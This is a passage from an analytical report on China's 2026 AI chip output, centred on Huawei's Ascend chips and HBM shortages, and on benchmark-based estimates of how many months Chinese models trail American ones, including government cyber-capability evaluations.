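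That memory came mostly from South Korea. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. Patel and colleagues estimate the total Chinese stock at 13 million stacks. A 910C uses eight, so the stock was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects it to last into 2026. By either account, HBM is now the component that limits Chinese chip production.

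Packaging has not held Huawei back so far. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and the United States does not restrict exports of many packaging tools.

Huawei also redesigned its chip with a smaller die to suit SMIC's manufacturing. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none drops exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work, compared with about 35 percent of the Ascend 950's, which measure roughly 400 square millimetres. SMIC therefore gets more usable chips from each wafer, though each 950 does less arithmetic than a 910C.

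### What Huawei makes in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch calculated this by adding up the sources of memory and assigning each to the chip that can use it. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same processor dies, but the 950DT has faster memory than the 950PR.

| Chip | Memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
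| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI gives the units and the total of 880,000 H100e. The last column splits that total using Epoch AI's conversion rates, about half an H100 for a 950 and about 0.8 for a 910C. By the same method, Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Huawei will therefore produce a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much computing power, or 6 percent in Epoch AI's most favourable case for Huawei.

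News reports often give Huawei's 2026 output as 750,000 chips. The Hindustan Times article, for example, says that Huawei plans to make around 750,000 of its "latest chip" this year. Epoch AI takes that number to mean the 950PR alone, which is consistent with a total twice as large. A separate Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds matches Epoch AI's figure. Treating 750,000 as Huawei's total output leaves out more than half of that output's computing power.

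The memory split is less certain than the total. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative" because it infers the volume from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Sources also disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and describes it as HBM of its own design, as does Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops, because it has only half the 910C's bandwidth and because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. The quantities support Epoch AI's view. At the 112 gigabytes that Tom's Hardware gives for a 950PR card, 750,000 chips would need more than three times as much HBM as the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can supply. If the 950PR's memory is true HBM, China is much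 further along in making it than anyone has documented.

Epoch AI's figure for one year of Chinese chip production, 880,000 H100 equivalents, nearly matches the 904,000 that ChinaTalk counted in April for all Chinese-made chips then in existence. Domestic production is therefore growing fast by Chinese standards. But 880,000 is well short of the "Millions" that Jensen Huang gave as his answer in April. Huawei's shipments from 2024 through 2026 do total about 2.8 million units, but those are worth well under two million H100s.

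### How the 2025 forecast turned out

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that, assuming no smuggling, China would make fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025. They expected the stockpile of TSMC dies to run out within nine months and the foreign HBM even sooner. They thought CXMT would make about two million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that without more foreign memory Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends.

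The predicted date for the die stockpile to run out looks about right, although nobody outside Huawei has confirmed it. The chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain roughly two million dies, and making them would have used 2.5 million if packaging ruined a fifth. SMIC made some of these dies, so part of the stockpile was left for 2026. Epoch AI projects that it will run out during the year. The stock of foreign memory lasted longer than Patel and colleagues predicted. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

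SemiAnalysis's forecast for Chinese HBM did well, since Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 units is just below its range. But this is a weak test, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also assumes a 950DT with 96 gigabytes, whereas the forecast counted 910Cs, which have 128, so Huawei is getting less Chinese memory than the similar unit counts suggest.

The forecast was wrong about the total, which is 50% above its ceiling of one million. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as "not suitable for the leading language models". Huawei used it for half of its 2026 chips by giving those chips a narrower task. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once. This stage, called prefill, takes a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory traffic. The model then writes the answer piece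 by piece, a stage called decode, and has to read its stored numbers from memory again for every piece. Huawei sells the 950PR, which has the slower memory, for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can do both.

Without the 950PR, Huawei would make 750,000 chips in 2026, slightly fewer than the 805,000 it made in 2025, and without smuggled memory it would make about 520,000. Patel and colleagues were therefore right that the HBM controls would reduce the number of chips with fast memory, but they wrongly assumed that Huawei needed fast memory for every chip. The American Action Forum's argument about adaptation fits this case quite well. But the adaptation produced a chip for serving users, and nobody claims that the 950PR is good for training.

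### Chinese memory and the bottleneck after it

CXMT, based in Hefei, is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but it makes very little HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that it used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. In their model, yields are about 35 percent for the memory dies and 70 percent for the finished stacks, so only about a quarter of the HBM output is usable.

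China's HBM shortage is due partly to American controls and partly to CXMT's commercial incentives. Ordinary DRAM is so scarce worldwide that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in early 2026. CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, and at a better margin. Wang and colleagues note that CXMT's stock-market prospectus never mentions HBM, and they expect the government to push the company to make more of it. Beijing could therefore ease the shortage somewhat by making CXMT accept lower profits.

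By September CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation of memory that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use, and the chip designers Cambricon and T-Head were testing it, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports yields of 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at the South Korean company SK hynix, and test results closer to those of SK hynix's previous generation. It concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. It found no confirmed production at XMC, the smaller maker in Epoch AI's model. Excluding XMC would remove fewer than 30,000 of the 240,000 chips.

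A new memory design may give Huawei another way to improve its chips. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, describes the design, which is listed in the programme of a 2027 engineering conference. Its connection to the processor is twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest international standard, and Huawei joins whole wafers directly instead of drilling vertical connections through each layer. The Ascend 960, due in early 2027, should have a memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second with Huawei's own memory, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300. The design is public only in outline, and Huawei doesn't say who makes its memory. Joining wafers this way requires very precise alignment, which could lower yields.

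In Epoch AI's model, more memory would help Huawei less each year because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026, with 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which would still put it about 100 times ahead. Huawei would then be making the equivalent of about a million H100s a year, hardly more than it makes in 2026 with its stockpiles, smuggled parts and slower memory.

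The 9 is uncertain because it assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes of memory, and reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. With a terabyte, the figure would drop to between 2 and 3, and memory would still be Huawei's main problem in 2028. Epoch AI's baseline also leaves out chips like the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's 2026 output, so it probably underestimates Huawei's total. But even if smuggled HBM were ten times domestic production in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, Huawei would still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

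An Ascend chip is weaker than an Nvidia chip mainly because SMIC cannot print transistors as densely as TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC, which has no EUV machines, to stay at about this level until the end of the decade. Huawei plans to compensate by putting larger dies, or more of them, in each package. On Huawei's roadmap, the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, nearly matches the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, but the earlier launch helps only if Huawei can get the memory it needs. Huawei wants to start stacking processor dies on top of each other in 2030, but Nvidia will probably do so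 two years earlier, with much finer transistors.

Other Chinese designers add relatively little computing power. If Huawei makes 80 percent of the domestic AI total, the others together would add about 220,000 H100e in 2026. Cambricon, the best known of them, is ByteDance's second-largest domestic supplier, after Huawei. TrendForce reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company, is shipping 100,000 chips to ByteDance this year. These companies need the same scarce HBM as Huawei, and Epoch AI assumes that as they grow, Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

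Chinese chip designers may also run short of dies. Some used Samsung and TSMC to make their chips, and Mint's *China’s AI race*, citing Reuters, says that TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and redirected them to older processes. More designers will therefore compete for capacity at SMIC, which export controls keep from expanding freely. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that Huawei's new factories might together outproduce SMIC by 2026, but nobody has since shown that they do. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reported in December that the three companies wanted to buy more Chinese chips for 2027 and that production could not keep pace.

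JPMorgan expects domestic chips to meet about 80 percent of China's demand for AI infrastructure by 2028, up from about 40 percent in 2025, according to World Journal's *中國算力助攻 AI大模型獲利爆發*. This forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's figures because market share doesn't measure total computing power. If Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia chips, Huawei can win most of the market while the country gets less computing power than it would otherwise have bought.

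### Linking weaker chips into larger systems

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, which works well only if the links between them are fast. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, each of which can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Traffic that leaves the rack slows to about a ninth of that. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical fibre between racks. Each chip can send only 400 gigabytes a second, but all 384 can do so at once without slowing each other down.

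By the conversion rates used so far, a CloudMatrix has the computing power of about 300 H100s, and a rack of 72 Blackwell chips has the power of about 180. Huawei's system is two-thirds more powerful because it uses more than five times as many chips.

The extra chips raise the total cost. TrendForce reports that a 910C board now sells for more than 110,000 yuan, so 384 of them cost at least $6.3 million. Seventy-two B300s cost about $2.9 million at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each. Neither total includes racks, cables or cooling. For the newer 950DT, Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 and found that Huawei and Nvidia offered the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, so a B300 bought at the manufacturer's price provides almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar. The two chips would be about equal for a Chinese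 company that pays one and a half times to twice the manufacturer's price for a B300 on the grey market.

The systems also use more electricity, because older transistors need more energy for the same arithmetic and because thousands of optical modules and switches also draw power. Huang is right that this matters less in China, where power is plentiful. The number of chips the systems need is a bigger constraint. ServerNews reports that Huawei has put more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 systems into service, each of which can hold 384 910C chips. If they are full, they contain about 384,000 chips, more than half of the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues estimate for 2025.

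Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips. At that size, the chips can no longer all send data at full speed at once. Each rack holds 64 chips, each pod has 16 racks, and the whole system has eight pods. Data moving between distant chips crosses shared links that can become congested. The figure of one terabyte a second per chip measures how much each chip can send into the network, and a distant chip may receive much less.

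This design is better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate blocks and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Many recent models are built this way. Spreading the blocks over a very large group of chips means each weak chip has less to store and compute. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia on these models, but Huawei has not published measurements of how fast the large system runs under load. If these systems used only 950DTs, all 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill 39 systems.

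### Can laboratories train a frontier model on Ascends?

Running a trained model, known as inference, is much easier on Chinese chips than training one. A laboratory can split inference into thousands of independent jobs, and if a chip fails, the laboratory can restart just that job on another chip. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, and one failure or slow link can hold up all the rest. Software is another obstacle. The most demanding laboratories have used Nvidia's CUDA software for years, and Epoch AI considers Huawei's equivalent, CANN, years behind.

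DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, relaying the Wall Street Journal in January 2026, describes a similar failure in 2025 with chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. DeepSeek then did some of the training on Nvidia chips, allegedly smuggled, and the work moved forward. The two accounts may partly describe the same events. Both rest on unnamed sources, but Patel and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips were delaying DeepSeek's next model.

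DeepSeek then adapted its models to Ascends for inference. It designed V4, its 2026 flagship, partly to run well on them (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). A model trained on one kind of chip can run on another, so a company that serves its users on Ascends can keep its Nvidia chips for training. Since inference takes most of the compute that Chinese models need, Chinese chips could relieve much of the shortage even if nobody pre-trained a large model on them.

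Some training on Huawei's Ascend chips does work. In June, James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported the Shenzhen government's claim that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs had adjusted all the parameters of a very large DeepSeek model. Post-training refines an existing model, usually with far less computing than it took to build. The cluster was equivalent to fewer than 800 H100s. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote at the same time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai has also claimed to have trained on Huawei hardware. Such a claim is useful evidence only if the developer says how large the model was and whether all of its pre-training was done on Huawei chips.

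DeepSeek's next flagship, V5, would be a much better test. In October, Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Huawei engineers were working in DeepSeek's offices and taking its advice on the design of future chips. By then, DeepSeek had published its own software for the Ascend 950, including routines for arithmetic and for moving data between chips. It measured the routines' speed on an experimental, hand-tuned set-up, and fast routines do not show that a whole training run will work reliably.

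Reports disagree about whether V5's training has begun. UDN's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」*, a Taiwanese account of mainland coverage from October, said that DeepSeek was still running tests and would start pre-training on the 950DT at the end of 2026 at the earliest. On 4 November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) described the training as a plan, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, put it in 2027. Later in November, the Hindustan Times article said that DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on Ascends, citing people familiar with the matter. These accounts could all be true if DeepSeek has been running trials or training smaller versions before the main run. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have finished a large run by November, because the 950DT only became available in the last quarter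 of 2026.

On 1 December, DeepSeek followed with inference figures from about two hours of live use of a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend 950DT chips. At the same prices, each Ascend chip generated about 37 percent as much revenue per hour as a rival chip, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. DeepSeek didn't name the rival in the figures, but World Journal identifies it as an Nvidia Blackwell.

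That is a good result for a chip with about 17 percent of the Blackwell's peak arithmetic speed. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* attributes it to memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model writes its answer. The Ascend has half as much bandwidth as the Blackwell. In prefill, where arithmetic matters more, the Ascend handled about 26,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second and the Blackwell about 78,000. Pre-training also depends heavily on arithmetic, so this one-to-three ratio is the better guide to how the Ascend would perform there. Even that ratio may overstate the Ascend's performance, because pre-training requires thousands of chips to stay synchronized and prefill does not. Deutsche Bank's analysts, cited by World Journal, were impressed by the economics of inference on Ascends but still thought large-scale pre-training would need advanced chips abroad.

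DeepSeek may soon have enough Ascend chips to try training a frontier model on them. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reports that it plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, though mainly for inference. These would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. If DeepSeek used them all for training and sustained a third of their peak speed, which would be difficult with Ascend's software, it could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about three and a half months. But Grok 4 is a 2025 model. If training compute for frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier training run one year later would take the same chips almost a year and a half.

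## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models between a couple of weeks and about eight months behind the best American ones. The gap varies by type of task, and analysts use different methods to convert test scores into months.

### From test scores to months

Analysts can measure the gap in time by comparing models' release dates and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply results improve with ability, then finds the level of ability that best explains each model's results. This lets it compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, but for reference, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen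 by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). K3 therefore trailed by 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model that beat it, or by 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last one it beat. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the gap between about three and eight months even if every American score were exact.

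Comparing adjacent models works badly when releases are far apart. An alternative is to fit a trend line to the record-setting models and find when it reached a given score. Epoch AI's line for the frontier reached K3's score around 10 February, 5.1 months before K3 appeared. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) fitted one line to each country's best models and got a gap of 6.1 months. This gap is longer partly because a line through all the leading Chinese models smooths out K3's jump, and partly because scaling01 used a lower, preliminary score for K3. Trend lines depend less on the timing of single releases, but they are slow to reflect a real change of pace.

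All these figures are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago American models were at the current Chinese level. A forward-looking gap is the time Chinese models will need to reach today's American level. The backward-looking gap is roughly the American lead in points divided by the American rate of progress, and the forward-looking gap is the same lead divided by the Chinese rate. With a lead of 10 points and an American rate of 14 points a year, the backward-looking gap is 8.6 months. If Chinese models improved by 10 points a year, they would need 12 months to gain those 10 points.

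scaling01 made such a forecast for Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that came up in Jensen Huang's interview. Anthropic had scored it only on the company's own version of the index, which scaling01 converted to an ECI of about 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90 percent range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot and Z.ai are improving faster than the Chinese average, and their own lines get there in late December 2026, after 8.6 and 8.8 months. But these lines used the preliminary K3 score of 155.5. Starting from the official score and improving at the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 gives for Moonshot, the company would reach 161 in October 2026, only six and a half months after Mythos Preview. Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that same month, so its ECI score would be a good test of the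 shorter forecast.

Release dates also don't show how long a laboratory has had a model. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month to the true gap. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so only the difference between the two countries' delays affects the gap, and nobody outside the companies knows that difference.

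The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which calculated the gap for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and looked back to when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4, released in March 2023.

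In Epoch AI's comparison for January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four to seven months, depending on how the lag is measured. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The lag is four months if an open model counts as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin, and six months if the open model must score strictly higher. The average gap in index scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

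### Why a lead of 2.7 percent says little

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, puts the American lead at 2.7 percent. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". These figures make the two countries sound almost level.

Stanford's figure is a difference of 39 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Users vote for the better of two models' answers, and each model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. A model that is *d* points ahead has an expected share of wins of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With a 39-point lead, the American model is expected to win about 56 of every 100 comparisons with the Chinese model.

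The 2.7 percent comes from dividing those 39 points by a rating of about 1,450, but an Elo scale has an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6 percent without changing any win rates. Winning 56 to 44 is a small lead, but it measures which answers people prefer, and two models can both answer everyday questions well while one is far better at hard ones. Converting the lead into time also requires checking when an American model first reached the Chinese model's rating.

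### DeepSeek V4 and the choice of tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the frontier. It performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, it looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

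CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

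The results on individual benchmarks, in percent, varied a great deal.

| Benchmark | Who can run it | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school competition mathematics) | Anyone | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Anyone | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Anyone | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Anyone | 32 | 46 | 71 |
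| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | ARC Prize Foundation | 46 | 63 | 79 |

A model can score higher on a public benchmark because its developer tuned it to the test or because the questions leaked into its training data. Held-out benchmarks guard against this by keeping their tasks secret. V4 did much worse on the two held-out benchmarks in the table than on most of the public ones, but its largest gap, 39 points behind GPT-5.5, was on the public hacking challenges. Difficulty explains part of this pattern, because a mathematics test on which every model scores above 90 percent has little room to show a gap.

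ServerNews reported that critics complained outsiders could not reproduce the results from two closed benchmarks. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* described the evaluation less charitably, as the US government finding that US models do best on tests only it can run. Of the two benchmarks, only PortBench fits that description, since a private foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. CAISI states that it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

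ServerNews also relayed a complaint about a cost filter that left GPT-5.4 mini as the only American model for comparison. CAISI used that filter to compare prices, and it did not affect the eight-month estimate.

A stronger objection is that other measurements disagree with CAISI's. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the two countries, while the index from Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company, shows a roughly constant one. It added that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI does belong to the department that administers the export controls. But on DeepSeek V4, Epoch AI's independent index matches CAISI's result almost exactly. It gives V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier, 150.

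But Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scored higher on Epoch AI's index, at 151.0, and was five to six and a half months behind the American frontier. Eight months is a sound estimate for DeepSeek but too long for China as a whole. DeepSeek also improved quickly, and its August update of V4 Pro scored 155.2, which put the company about six to eight months behind.

CAISI's next major test found a shorter lag, of about six months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than three months old. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, about the same as DeepSeek V4 and well below Opus 4.8's 61 percent. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Its use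 of the prompt suggests that CAISI was not trying to make the model look bad.

In CAISI's earlier tests, too, Chinese models came closest to American ones at answering questions and were furthest behind on long tasks that require many correct steps in a row. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 trailed most in software engineering and hacking. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested that November, scored 89 percent on a broad test of knowledge, within a point of GPT-5, but solved 56 percent of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks, compared with GPT-5's 63 percent.

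### Cyber tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag on hacking tasks alone, using two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Their difficulty ranges from the level of a technically minded novice to that of an expert with over ten years' experience, and each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

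The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

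AISI concluded from these tests that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The evidence that the gap narrowed looks solid up to June 2026, and CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 had matched American models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April produced some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would make similar jumps. It also said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tuned its set-up to get the most out of them.

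### Kimi K3 as a test case

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and its release set off the sharpest disagreement so far about the size of the gap between American and Chinese models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* estimated the gap at a couple of weeks.

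Moonshot's own figures seemed to support them. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. In Epoch AI's first results on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

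Independent evaluators ranked K3 highly, though their rankings varied. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reported that K3 ranked first for building web pages on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis judged it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months between adjacent models, or 2.9 months between trend lines. More than half of that index's weight is on agentic tasks and short programming problems, K3's strongest areas. K3's preliminary ECI score implied a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's official score is almost two points higher but still falls between the same two American models, so the estimate did not change.

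The weakest results came from the joint cyber tests in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and must build a working attack from it. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it for 20. In "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

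The institutes did not convert these scores into months, and a wide gap in scores need not mean a long delay when the frontier is moving fast. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent. K3 scored below both. GPT-5.5 had been released in April, almost three months earlier, so K3 was at least that far behind on this benchmark. It could be much further behind, since neither report gives scores for older American models. K3's overall cyber rating is also imprecise because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weaker at hacking because Anthropic's safety filters keep hacking material out of the answers a rival could distil.

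### Later models and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 167. The best American score until then was Fable 5's 162.5, about 5 points above K3. Astra widened the lead to 10 points, which is more than eight months of progress at the usual American rate. The backward-looking gap did not jump, because it grows by only one day for each day without a better Chinese model. On Astra's release date, that gap was six months, counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, which had already reached K3's level.

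Several Chinese models followed, but most of their published scores are on indexes that don't measure lag. On the September version of the Artificial Analysis index, Astra scored 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 58. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and cited 45 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). VentureBeat gave 39 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller model than DeepSeek's flagship. The Xiaomi, Z.ai and Kimi models were within about two points of one another, and all three were well below the American leaders.

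Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, looks much stronger in its developer's tests. According to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot reported that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming through a command line, compared with 58.2 for Astra and 66.4 for Opus 5.5. A month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave the model 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 65. Both sets of figures can be accurate, since Terminal-Bench covers only one skill, while the index covers many. Artificial Analysis had changed its method since September, so the 18-point difference is not evidence that the gap had widened over that period.

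Ahmed also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Opus 5.5. That lag is close to the average since 2023 and a month or two longer than K3's in July.

### Is the gap widening?

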